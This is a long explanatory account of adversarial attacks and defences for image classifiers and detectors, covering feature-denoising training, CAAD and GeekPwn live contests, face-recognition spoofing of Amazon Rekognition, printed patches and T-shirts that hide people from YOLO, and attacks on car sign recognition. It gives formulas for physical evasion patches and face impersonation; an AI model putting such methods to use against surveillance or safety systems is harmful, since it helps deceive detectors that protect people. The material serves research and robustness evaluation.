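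They made 110 passes through 1.28 million training photographs, which required over four billion gradient calculations for the attacks alone. Training ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer network, took about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 processors.

Before the team added any new parts, this network labelled 52.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly under a ten-step white-box PGD attack with a limit of 16. The best earlier result on the same test was 27.9%, from a method called adversarial logit pairing. That method used a different network, so the gap may not be due to training alone, but a smaller network, ResNet-101, still reached 49.7% with the new training.

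Training its own network also gave the team an advantage in the contest, because attackers could not practise on it in advance.

### Averaging features across the image

The team's new idea concerned the classifier's feature maps, which are grids of numbers, produced by each layer, that show how strongly the network responds to some pattern at each place in the picture. For an ordinary photograph, the strong responses are mostly on the object. When Xie and colleagues attacked a photograph of a digital clock so that the network labelled it "space heater", strong responses appeared all over the map, including places with nothing relevant in them. They called this feature noise. They admitted that they could show it in pictures but had no good way to measure it across different networks.

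To reduce the noise, they added blocks that use non-local means, a method from ordinary photograph restoration. The block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the list of feature values at position i, and yᵢ is the averaged version. The function f gives the weight of position j, and C(x) scales the total. In the simpler version of the block, f is the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ, meaning that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and C(x) is the number of positions. The version the team preferred, which it called Gaussian, is

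f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d )

θ and φ are two small transformations that the network learns (this θ has nothing to do with the classifier's settings above), and d is the number of feature channels. C(x) makes the weights add up to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention, which the transformer networks behind today's language models use.

Both versions give more weight to positions with similar features. In a picture of a dog, a patch of fur on the back is averaged mostly with other patches of fur, even those on the far side of the picture. Averaging preserves the patches' shared response to fur and partly cancels irregular disturbances. With 100 equally weighted patches and independent disturbances, the noise would shrink to a tenth of its original size. An attacker with access to the network can coordinate the disturbances so that they do not cancel, so the team trained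 the blocks on attacked pictures along with the rest of the network.

Averaging also removes useful detail, such as an edge or an eye that appears only once. The block therefore adds its result to the original features instead of replacing them:

zᵢ = W yᵢ + xᵢ

The "+ xᵢ" is the residual connection. W is a learned layer that decides how much of the averaged features to mix in. Without the residual connection, the network did not train. Removing only W cut accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%. That is worse than the plain network without the blocks, which scored 39.2% even under a 2,000-step attack.

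### What the blocks added

Xie and colleagues tested several versions of ResNet-152 against the five best attacks of 2017, with changes of up to 32, a test that TSAIL's denoiser had failed.

| Network | Correct against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 alone | 43.1% |
| With four blocks that do no averaging | 44.1% |
| With four blocks that average only nearby positions | 43.6% to 44.4% |
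| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With non-local blocks throughout | 49.5% |

Most of the score came from adversarial training. The network scored 43.1% without any added blocks, and four Gaussian blocks raised that by 3.3 points. One of those points probably came from the extra layers, because blocks that did no averaging also added a point. Blocks that averaged only over nearby positions did no better than blocks with no averaging, so the rest of the gain came from averaging across the whole image.

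The network with blocks placed throughout gained 6.4 points over the plain version. Xie and colleagues did not test a network with empty blocks throughout, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from averaging rather than from the larger network. The contest entry used blocks throughout a different network, ResNeXt-101.

The blocks did not improve a classifier that the team trained and tested on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of 78.9%, which is the normal variation between training runs. This fits the team's view that the blocks remove a kind of noise that ordinary pictures do not cause.

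### Later attacks on the winner

CAAD's attackers had no access to the winning network. Xie and colleagues also tested it in the white-box setting, where the attacker could calculate gradients through the averaging blocks. With a perturbation limit of 16, it labelled 56.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly after ten steps of PGD and 40.4% after 100. The team's ResNet-152 with four of these blocks did better, scoring 45.5% after 100 steps and 42.6% after 2,000.

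These white-box attacks all targeted random labels, as in training. Attacks aimed at causing any wrong answer would probably have lowered the scores further. The perturbation limit was also half the contest's.

The team published its trained networks, so others could attack them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, ran several targeted attacks on them with a perturbation limit of 16. Their own method keeps a running average of the gradients, as the momentum attack does, and also gives each pixel value its own step size and produces a series of adversarial images instead of one. The table shows how often each attack made a network output the chosen label.

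| Attack | ResNet-152 without blocks, 100 steps | ResNet-152 with blocks, 100 steps | ResNeXt-101 with blocks, 10 steps | ResNeXt-101 with blocks, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.04% | 27.65% | 5.00% | 31.56% |
| Momentum | 24.63% | 22.07% | 3.44% | 23.78% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 35.07% | 31.52% | 17.54% | 36.36% |

The new method's main advantage was speed. After ten steps it succeeded more than three times as often as PGD against ResNeXt-101, the winning design, but after 100 steps its lead was only about five percentage points. The momentum attack did worse than plain PGD. Its strength is making examples that transfer to other models, which doesn't help an attacker who already has the target model.

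These success rates are lower than the accuracy reported by Xie and colleagues might suggest because they count only pictures that receive the attacker's chosen label. After 100 steps of PGD, 40.4% of pictures keep their correct label and 59.6% are mislabelled. About half of the mislabelled pictures have the attacker's chosen label, and the rest have some other wrong label. Many of the rest were probably mislabelled before the attack, since a similar network mislabelled about a third of unaltered pictures.

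Wang and colleagues' results also support the earlier estimate of what the blocks contribute. On ResNet-152, the blocks lowered the success rate of PGD by 3.4 points and that of the new method by 3.6. In Xie and colleagues' tests, four blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 points against a ten-step attack and 3.4 points against a 2,000-step one.

The winning defence therefore became weaker when attackers got a copy, but it did not collapse as the 2017 denoiser had.

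### Robust classifiers since 2018

Researchers have since built stronger classifiers mostly by training larger networks on larger sets of attacked pictures. They usually measure progress with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The scoring is all-or-nothing, since a picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences this way.

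Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small pictures in ten categories, with a limit of 8. The leading entry labels 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of ordinary ones correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that this required training on 500 million samples, many of them synthetic.

The second-place entry shows why a fixed set of attacks is not enough to test a defence. It added a filtering step, MeanSparse, to the leading network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the filter lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the same network without the filter. The 2017 denoiser had the same problem on a much larger scale.

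ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, so training on attacked pictures takes much more computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) addresses this problem, and its largest network, trained on a far larger collection than ImageNet, labelled about 71% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, a record at the time.

That figure is for a perturbation limit of 4, which is a quarter of the limit Xie and colleagues trained with and an eighth of CAAD's. It is still the usual limit for ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four classifiers trained at a limit of 4 and evaluated 17 more from RobustBench at the same limit. Because the limits differ, the gap between 71% at a limit of 4 and 50.6% at CAAD does not measure how much defences have improved.

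Most robust classifiers score well below the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers labelled an average of 46.69% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4.

### The price on ordinary pictures

Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. The ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues trained on attacked pictures labelled 62.32% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 78.91% for the same network with normal training. The version with denoising blocks lost about 14 points instead of 17.

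The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has become smaller, partly because the usual limit is lower. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.52 points less accurate on these pictures than ordinary classifiers of the same design, though one lost 20.51 points and another gained 0.39. The ten most robust classifiers averaged 77.94%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. That second comparison is less fair because the best ordinary classifier has a different design, which may explain much of its lead.

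These averages give a rough estimate of when adversarial training reduces mistakes overall. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, while a robust one gets 46.69% of them right but is 8.52 percentage points less accurate on other pictures. The robust classifier then makes fewer mistakes in total only if attackers produce more than about 15% of the pictures, and few services face attacks on that scale.

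The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often are not. A photo album that mislabels one more picture in twelve annoys its users, while a filter that lets through a single banned picture may have failed at its main purpose. A company could use the ordinary classifier for most pictures and send only suspicious ones to the robust classifier, but an attacker would then try to make altered pictures look normal.

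## Attacks performed live on stage, 2018 to 2022

GeekPwn held the first CAAD CTF, the live version of CAAD, at the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2018, and two more in Shanghai. Contestants altered pictures in front of an audience and learned immediately whether the attack had worked. Cihang Xie and Yuxin Wu, two members of the team that won the online defence track, won one of the Shanghai contests on the day GeekPwn announced the online results.

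| | Las Vegas, August 2018 | Shanghai, October 2018 | Shanghai, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The other teams' classifiers | Systems chosen by the organisers, including one of Amazon's | An image classifier and a face recogniser |
| First | TSAIL | IYSWIM | TSAIL |
| Second | NorthwestSec | OWLET | not reported |
| Third | YYZZ | TSAIL | not reported |

The online contest ran every attack against every defence on a large set of photographs, but on stage each team had only a few, so one success could decide the result.

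### Las Vegas: six teams and a random draw

Before the event, LG_Cat, a user of the Hak5 hacking forum, posted the rules. Six teams would each bring a classifier and play six rounds. In each round, a team received a new picture and had to alter it so that another team's classifier gave it a label the judges chose. According to KEEN, a random draw on the day decided which team attacked which.

A machine-translated Chinese article on Alibaba Cloud's website (2018) reported that the attackers could not see the classifier's design, its loss or its outputs for other pictures. The contest therefore required targeted attacks that transferred to an unknown model, and such attacks rarely worked at the time. In *High Frequenzy Targeted Attacks*, a talk at GeekPwn's side event, Zhao and Zhao (2018) said that targeted attacks were difficult to transfer. The speakers were probably the third-placed team,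 YYZZ, whose name matches their initials.

The contest also tested each classifier's accuracy, because a useless one could otherwise have done well. An attack counted only if it produced one particular wrong label, so a classifier that labeled every picture "teapot" would have resisted almost every attack.

TSAIL won with the methods it had used online. It combined several common networks, including Inception-v4, ResNet and DenseNet, and followed their gradients with momentum. NorthwestSec, which came second, also used an iterative attack on several models. Both teams assumed that an opponent had started from a network similar to one of theirs.

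Little is known about TSAIL's defence on stage. The article on Alibaba Cloud's site describes two of the group's research ideas without establishing that the team used either of them in Las Vegas. The first is a training loss called reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary training pushes the network to give the right label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the goal:

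J_R(x, y) = −(1 / (L − 1)) Σ_{i≠y} log F(x)ᵢ

L is the number of labels, and F(x)ᵢ is the probability the network gives to label i. Training with this loss makes the network give the right label the lowest score and all the others equal scores. The program then reverses the sign of every logit, so the right label gets the highest probability and the wrong labels split the rest evenly.

Altering a picture tends to make the leftover probability, the share not given to the top label, less evenly spread. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a teapot, much of the leftover probability often stays on "dog". The program measures the evenness by calculating the entropy of the leftover probability. With 1,000 labels, a perfectly even spread has an entropy of 6.9. If "dog" holds half of the leftover probability, the entropy falls to about 4.1, and the program can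 flag the picture as suspicious.

The other idea was to give each label a fixed centre in the network's internal space and to place the centres as far apart as possible, so that an attacker has to move a picture further to reach another label's region. With three labels, the centres would form an equilateral triangle. TSAIL illustrated the first method on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, which are much easier to protect than ImageNet's. A later TSAIL defence used similar fixed centres, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke it with an attack designed specifically for that defence.

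KEEN published the placings but no scores, and with so few pictures, luck could have mattered a lot. Under the announced rules, each team made six attacks. A team whose attacks worked half the time would succeed at least five times out of six in about 11% of contests. The draw added more luck, since one team might face a weak classifier twice and another never. TSAIL's win is consistent with its record in the larger online contests, but alone it would be weak evidence that the group had the best attack.

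The contest's date is also slightly uncertain. KEEN's release gives 11 August, but the announcement gave the morning of 10 August. In a side-event recording held by TIB, the German national library of science and technology, someone introducing the next speakers, apparently Tencent's Blade Team, says the contest took place "yesterday". The side event ended on 11 August, so the announced date is probably right.

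### Shanghai, 2018: the host becomes Schwarzenegger

The Shanghai contest of 24 October 2018 used targets that an audience could follow more easily. Yicai Global reported that teams had to make AI systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, missiles for safe objects, and Jiang Changjian, a television presenter and the event's guest host, for Arnold Schwarzenegger. Only one team, IYSWIM (short for "if you see what I mean"), completed all three tasks. It fooled Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, in 20 minutes. The other five teams made about 90 attempts without success.

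Yicai Global described IYSWIM as a group of six Chinese hackers, but GeekPwn named only two members, Wu, who worked at Facebook AI Research, and Xie, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. The final had six teams, which probably explains the mistake. Yicai Global also wrote that the winners "broke into" Amazon's system, but they only gave it a picture for which it returned a wrong answer.

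Neither organisation named the models used in the spacecraft and missile tasks. They were plausibly ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose 1,000 labels include a space shuttle, a missile and a stone wall. The missile task may have been the easier of the two. If the judges accepted any harmless label, an attacker could aim for whichever was easiest to reach, while the spacecraft had to be classified as a stone.

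The Amazon task was harder because the teams could not download the target. Wu told Yicai Global that he had practised with open-source code he found online for FaceNet, a face-recognition model that Google researchers had designed. Like the model in a face lock, FaceNet turns each face into a list of numbers, so an attacker can alter a photograph x of Jiang to bring its list closer to the list for a photograph t of Schwarzenegger:

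min_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖², where no value in δ exceeds ε

Here f is the face model and δ is the perturbation. The method requires no knowledge of Amazon's model, but assumes that model relies on similar facial features. Xie had already published a way to make attacks transfer better by randomly resizing the image at each step. Neither he nor Wu is on record as saying they used it on stage, and the formula is the standard approach, not a documented account of theirs.

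This was a real result against a commercial service, and the 90 failures suggest that it was difficult. The attempts were not independent, because each team kept refining its own picture, and Yicai Global did not make clear whether all 90 were aimed at Amazon. If they had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a 3.3% chance of success per attempt would have produced at least one success in 90 attempts about 95% of the time.

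The attack is harder to judge because it is unknown how many attempts IYSWIM itself made, how large the perturbation was, and how confident Rekognition was in the match. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can submit a picture repeatedly may succeed by luck. A method that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

Confidence scores matter just as much in face recognition. Rekognition's face comparison, a separate function from celebrity recognition, returns a similarity score, and the customer sets the minimum score for a match. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service with unaltered pictures at the default threshold of 80% and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the police should use a stricter threshold. An audience can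 therefore learn little from a wrong name on a screen unless the score is also shown.

Yicai Global linked the demonstration to unstaffed shops and to a Hangzhou restaurant where customers could pay with a smile, but the connection is weak. Celebrity recognition labels famous faces in uploaded pictures, whereas a payment terminal takes its own photograph of the customer and usually checks that a living person is present. To fool a terminal, an attacker would have to wear or hold up something that still worked when the terminal's camera photographed it.

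### Shanghai, 2019: Ivanka Trump at low confidence

The image contest at GeekPwn's event on 24 October 2019 had three rounds: a non-targeted attack, a targeted attack and an attack on face recognition. The fullest account is a live report on Kanxue, a Chinese security forum. Most of the report's posts open with the same sentence, and many end with the same promise to report flaws to manufacturers, so they probably reproduce GeekPwn's press text.

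TSAIL scored well in the first two rounds. In the third, it altered a photograph of the event's host, the football commentator Huang Jianxiang, and the system identified him as Ivanka Trump. The system's confidence was very low, but the attempt counted as a success under the rules, and TSAIL won with 229.77 points. The forum gave no maximum score and no scores for other teams. The decimals suggest that the judges measured something more detailed than wins and losses, such as the share of pictures fooled or the size of the changes.

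A face classifier can rank the wrong person first with very low confidence. If it divided its probability evenly among 10,000 people, each would get 0.01%, so a name with only 1% could lead comfortably. A contest that scores only the top name would accept this result, but a product that reports matches only above 80% would return no name. At that threshold, TSAIL's attack would have failed to pass Huang off as Ivanka Trump, though it might still have stopped the system from recognising him.

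A team from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab attacked fingerprint readers at the same event and described more clearly which products it could fool. An audience member left a fingerprint on a drinking glass. The team photographed it with a special technique, reconstructed the print with its own app, and cut a copy on an engraving machine. The copy fooled several devices with ultrasonic, capacitive or optical sensors. Chen Yu, one of the contestants, advised people to wipe their prints off things they had touched. The lab had already contacted several manufacturers.

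Xuanwu's attack presented an imitation to the sensor, like holding a photograph up to a parcel locker, so it did not need an adversarial example. But it worked on three types of real product, starting from an object that a stranger had touched on the spot. TSAIL's face attack had one reported success, against a system that the forum did not identify.

### How a sheet of paper hides a person

GeekPwn's 2019 event had an "invisibility" contest as well as a speech task. Three teams, Hiding Cat, NISLer and TSAIL, printed patterns on sheets of A4 paper. When audience members held the sheets to their chests in front of a camera, YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, failed to detect the people holding them.

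*Building Towards Invisible Cloak*, a 2018 paper, had already proposed a physical attack on YOLO. In Las Vegas that year, Joey Bose, whose name KEEN printed as "Jose Boey", had demonstrated an attack on face detectors. He trained a network to produce the changes, so it could attack a new picture without a new search. However, his attack altered image files, whereas a person in front of a camera has to carry the pattern that fools the detector.

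Detection is harder than classification because a detector must find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. YOLOv3 does this in a single pass. At a common setting, it shrinks the picture to 416 by 416 pixels and divides it into three grids, of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells. The network predicts three boxes per cell, for a total of 10,647. For each box, it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to be a person. The program multiplies the two figures, keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, and removes duplicates.

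To hide somebody, the attacker has to push every box around that person below the threshold. Many boxes may cover the same body, and the detector succeeds if one of them survives. The attacker therefore concentrates on the highest score. In April 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium published a well-known attack of this kind, which they printed on cardboard. A general form of the method is

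min_p E_{x,t} [ maxᵢ sᵢ(x ⊕ t(p)) ] + λ · TV(p) + μ · NPS(p)

Here p is the pattern to print, x is a photograph of people, and t is a random change to the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. ⊕ means pasting the changed pattern onto the person's body, and sᵢ is the detector's "person" score for box i. E averages over many photographs and random changes. The last two terms make the pattern printable, and λ and μ set their weights.

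The program starts with any pattern, calculates how each pixel affects the highest score, and changes the pattern to lower that score. This is a gradient attack like the one on the panda, except that the pixels can change by any amount, so the pattern can be garish, and the attacker controls only the sheet, which covers about a tenth of the front of an adult's body. The pattern can still affect much larger boxes because the network scores each box using a wide area of the picture, and strong false signals from the chest can outweigh the evidence from the head and legs.

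The random changes make the pattern work outside the computer. Without them, the program would fit the pattern to one exact arrangement of pixels, which no camera would reproduce. If an adult 1.70 metres tall fills 300 of the picture's 416 rows, an A4 sheet on their chest covers about 37 by 52 pixels. At twice the distance, it covers about 19 by 26. If the person turns by 45 degrees, the sheet becomes about 30% narrower. A printer can put several million dots on the sheet, but that detail doesn't reach the detector, so the pattern has to rely on broad shapes.

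The total variation (TV) term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine speckle that the camera would blur away. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. Printed colours still differ from those on a screen, and stage lighting changes them again. Varying the brightness and contrast during the search makes the pattern less sensitive to some of these changes. An attacker can also print a draft, photograph it under the expected light and correct the colours.

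Kanxue did not describe the three teams' methods. The trained YOLOv3 network was public, so if the organisers used that version, the teams had a large advantage over the Las Vegas contestants because they could calculate gradients on the model they would face. The contest would then have been close to a white-box attack, with printing and photography as the main obstacles.

The sheets had to work on people from the audience, whose shape and clothes the teams could not have prepared for. But the forum did not report how many sheets each team tried, how far away the holders stood, or how long they stayed hidden. It also did not mention a control. A blank sheet of paper held to the chest also hides part of the body, so testing one would have shown how much the pattern contributed. Detectors normally recognise people who are partly covered, so the pattern probably accounted for most of the effect.

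### From paper to a T-shirt

Xu and colleagues soon measured how reliable this kind of disguise was. In *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World* (2020), they printed a pattern on a shirt and tested it against YOLOv2, the version before the one used at GeekPwn. The pattern evaded the detector in 74% of cases when they inserted it digitally and in 57% when somebody wore the shirt. A leading earlier physical method reached 18%.

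An adversarial pattern is harder to make work on a shirt than on a sheet of paper because cloth folds and stretches as the wearer walks, moving neighbouring parts of the pattern in different directions. Earlier attacks had mostly used rigid objects such as glasses frames, stop signs and cardboard, for which rotation and scaling cover nearly every change. Xu and colleagues added the deformations of cloth to the random changes in the search, and believed they were the first to do so.

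They also designed a pattern to fool two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, using min-max optimisation, which gives more weight to the detector that is currently harder to fool. Without that weighting, the search can keep improving against the easier detector while making no progress against the other. Team RNG had tackled the same imbalance in its CAAD attack by switching off classifiers it had already fooled.

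The 57% success rate in the researchers' tests was a share of video frames, so the detector still found the wearer in the other 43%. An alarm that goes off after a single detection would catch the wearer almost at once, but one that waits for several detections in a row, as many do to avoid false alarms, would be easier to evade. The success of a physical attack therefore depends on how the surrounding system uses the detector's output. An audience watching a screen for a few seconds cannot tell whether the attack would beat such a system.

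### After 2019

Too little is recorded about GeekPwn's contests on person detection, driving systems and forged faces in 2020, 2021 and 2022 to establish their rules, target models and winners, so they are much harder to assess than those of 2018 and 2019. The evidence is clearer for cloud computing, which was already a large part of the 2019 event. In that year's cloud contest, six teams attempted 16 attack scenarios at four levels of difficulty. The winner, 0ops, solved nine, and no team solved any at the hardest level.

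GeekPwn and Tencent's Yunding Lab repeated the cloud contest in 2020. CTFtime (2020), a website that lists hacking competitions, shows an online qualifying round over the weekend of 11 July. Teams earned points by solving set tasks, and an in-person final was to follow. The contest also included an open challenge for attacks on cloud systems. The targets were ordinary software, and the organisers wanted the set-up to be more like a working cloud service than it had been the year before.

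Baidu's security division also held a hacking contest on autonomous driving, with 24 teams, on 26 September 2020. UC Irvine's *ASGuard Wins Baidu AutoDriving CTS Competition* (2020) called it the first capture-the-flag competition to focus on autonomous driving. The university's team won. Weilin Xu, an intern at Baidu's X-Lab, had already given a talk on self-driving cars at GeekPwn in Las Vegas in 2018, "Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars", which demonstrated attacks that fooled camera-based perception.

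Fooling a car's camera system for a moment does not necessarily make the car do anything dangerous. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on attacking the AI in self-driving cars, describes two gaps that an attacker has to cross. First, the attacker can change only things in the street, such as a sign or a patch of road, and those changes must reach the AI component in a useful form. Second, the component's mistake must change how the whole vehicle drives. Junjie Shen and Qi Alfred Chen, who co-wrote the survey, were on the team that won Baidu's contest.

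An attack that fools one component of a car may not change how the car drives. In the driving tests on the website for *SoK*, an attack on stop signs apparently worked only at 10 miles per hour and failed at every speed from 15 to 30. The likely reason is stopping distance. At a gentle braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and about 30 metres to stop from 30. The faster car has to recognise the sign from much further away, where the attacker's pattern covers few pixels and probably has little effect.

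Testing attacks on a real road at every speed and distance and in every kind of weather is expensive. *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform that combines simulation with physical equipment to test attacks on driving systems, which would let researchers cover many more conditions than they could on a stage or in a single test drive.

The most direct recent evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Ningfei Wang, Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in several commercial car models. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but few worked on the others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the original research had suggested.

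The researchers traced part of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory for some time or distance after first detecting it, so an attacker hiding a sign has to fool the camera during the whole approach. If a pattern hides a sign in 90% of frames and the camera takes 30 frames as the car approaches, the sign would stay hidden throughout in only about 4% of approaches, assuming the frames are independent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher, but a 90% success rate on single pictures still greatly overstates the danger. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist, because the pattern needs to work only once.

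## Adversarial contests run by Alibaba and other Chinese organisers

Alibaba, the Chinese online-shopping company, ran its adversarial contests on Tianchi, its website for data-science competitions. Teams prepared attacks at home on research models, not commercial products, and uploaded them to be ranked on a public leaderboard. The best-documented contest, in 2021, led to an attack that measures a classifier's robustness slightly more accurately than the standard test, using about a tenth of the computation.

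### Product photographs

Alibaba held an Adversarial AI Challenge with the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). IJCAI's advance notice dates the contest to February to May 2018, almost certainly a mistake for 2019. The notice lists the same three tracks as CAAD, but with product photographs instead of CAAD's images. Alibaba planned to release 110,000 of these photographs in 110 categories, and claimed that no earlier contest had used pictures from online shops.

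The choice of dataset suited the company. Yuan He, one of the organisers, worked on Alibaba's content moderation system, and a seller who wants to list a banned item has an obvious reason to alter its photograph. The data also reduced the computing needed to enter the defence track. ImageNet has about twelve times as many training photographs, so adversarial training on Alibaba's set would take roughly a twelfth of the computing per pass if the pictures were the same size. The data also helped attackers, who could train substitute models on the same photographs as the defenders.

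The notice covers only the organisers' plans. It does not specify how they would measure the size of a change, and it predates the results, so it does not include the number of teams that entered or the winners.

### Thirty defences with nothing hidden

In early 2021 Alibaba and TSAIL ran two contests alongside a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The contests were the sixth round of Alibaba's Security AI Challenger series. In the white-box contest, entrants wrote programs to attack adversarially trained classifiers.

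The organisers wanted to measure defences more accurately. If an attack fools a model on 40% of pictures, the model can be fooled on at least that many, but a stronger attack might fool it on more. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is, and when two attacks give different accuracies for the same defence, the lower one is closer to the truth.

*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with three stages. In the first, each attack ran against 15 defences, 13 trained on CIFAR-10's small images and two on ImageNet. The best 100 teams then faced 15 different defences, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could tune an attack to them. The best 20 teams faced the same secret defences in the final, with 10,000 images from each dataset instead of 1,000. The perturbation limit was 8 for CIFAR-10 and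 4 for ImageNet, and the score was the average share of images that the defences mislabelled.

The main restriction limited each program to an average of 200 forward passes per picture, in which the classifier labels it, and 100 backward passes, which calculate the gradient. As in CAAD, a good entry had to use limited computation efficiently.

The organisers chose only adversarially trained classifiers, partly because these give the same answer every time and have usable gradients, so the results do not apply to defences that clean or randomly alter the image. Seven of the 15 secret defences came from TSAIL's own research. Another was a feature-denoising network from Xie and colleagues, the CAAD defence winners.

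### A contest over one picture in ten

More than 1,600 teams entered, but they made only about 2,500 submissions, and the organisers counted about 100 high-quality attacks. Many teams probably did little beyond registering.

The top six scores ranged from 50.887 to 51.104. The final tested 10,000 pictures on each of 15 defences, giving 150,000 results, so the winner fooled a defence only about 325 more times than the team in sixth place. Fifth and sixth place were one or two results apart.

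The third-placed team, S3L from ShanghaiTech University, explained why the scores were so close. In its tests, about half of the pictures were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so teams could gain on each other only in the remaining 10%, which required many steps. S3L therefore first attacked each picture with a limit larger than the permitted one, for instance twice as large. If that failed, the program stopped attacking the picture and saved its remaining steps for others. The team estimated that this wrongly discarded about one picture in 10,000.

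BorderLine, the fourth-placed team, recorded how its first-stage score changed as it added techniques:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD with diversified starting points | 51.76 |
| The same, with a new target label at each restart | 52.09 |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23 |
| The same, with BorderLine's own starting points | 52.40 |

Better starting points accounted for most of the improvement. Programs usually attack a picture several times from different random starts, in case one attempt gets stuck. But random changes to the pixels barely affect the classifier's scores, so the attempts tend to end in similar places. The diversified method, which Tashiro and colleagues published in 2020, randomises the classifier's output instead. It draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each label and moves the picture in the direction

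v = ∇ₓ(wᵀf(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀf(x))‖

f(x) is the list of logits, and w is the list of random numbers. Each restart then begins at a point where the classifier's scores have shifted in a different pattern. Momentum, which was important to TSAIL's transfer attacks, added only 0.14 points here.

UM-SIAT, which placed second, kept the attack's gradient from vanishing when the classifier was very confident. Suppose a classifier has two labels and gives the right one a logit 40 higher than the wrong one. The wrong label's probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is lost to rounding, so the gradient disappears and the attack has no direction to follow. The team divided all the logits by the gap between the right label's logit and the highest of the others. In the example, the gap becomes 1 and the right label's probability falls to about 73%, which leaves a usable gradient.

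### The winning attack and the standard test

Three researchers from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China won as team "green hand". In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), Liu, Cheng and colleagues developed the entry into a general test of robustness.

To find out which random starting directions led to success, they first attacked 11 defences with the diversified method and collected the values of w behind each successful attack. These values were skewed, in ways that differed between defences. For some defences, the successful starts had raised the correct label's score, although an attacker would expect a good start to lower it. The team suspected that these defences had misleading gradients.

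Adaptive Auto Attack uses this pattern. Its first round is random. The program then adds up the w lists from all the successful attacks and records the sign of each label's total. In later rounds it draws the correct label's number mostly from the side that matches the sign of its total, between −0.5 and 0.1 if the total was negative. It sets one other randomly chosen label to 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the sign of that label's total, and leaves the rest random.

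The other part of the method is a rule for giving up. The program calculates a margin for each picture:

margin = max_{c≠y} f_c(x) − f_y(x)

The margin is the highest wrong label's logit minus the right label's, and it becomes positive when the attack succeeds. At each restart the program sorts the pictures by margin and drops the ones furthest from success. It drops none in the first round, 10% in the second, 20% in the third, and eventually 97%. The number of steps per round for the remaining pictures rises from 25 to 50.

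Liu and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack, the standard test, on 47 defences trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100. It gave a lower accuracy for every defence, by 0.1 points on average. AutoAttack needed 10.4 times as many forward passes and 5.4 times as many backward passes. Four of the CIFAR-10 defences show how much the results varied:

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Under AutoAttack | Under Adaptive Auto Attack | Forward passes saved | Backward passes saved |
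|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, largest network | 65.87% | 65.88% | 65.78% | 11.4 times fewer | 5.9 times fewer |
| MART | 65.04% | 56.29% | 56.20% | 11.6 times fewer | 5.9 times fewer |
| Interpolation | 68.70% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 2.6 times fewer | 1.5 times fewer |
| Regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.89% | 1.4 times fewer | 2.1 times fewer |

The gain in accuracy is small, since a tenth of a point is ten of the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's test set, and AutoAttack had already exposed the last two defences. The gain in speed is more useful. On the ULAT network, AutoAttack used about 5,120 forward and 1,290 backward passes per picture, while the new attack used about 449 and 220. That is still more than twice what the contest allowed, so the published version differs slightly from the program that won.

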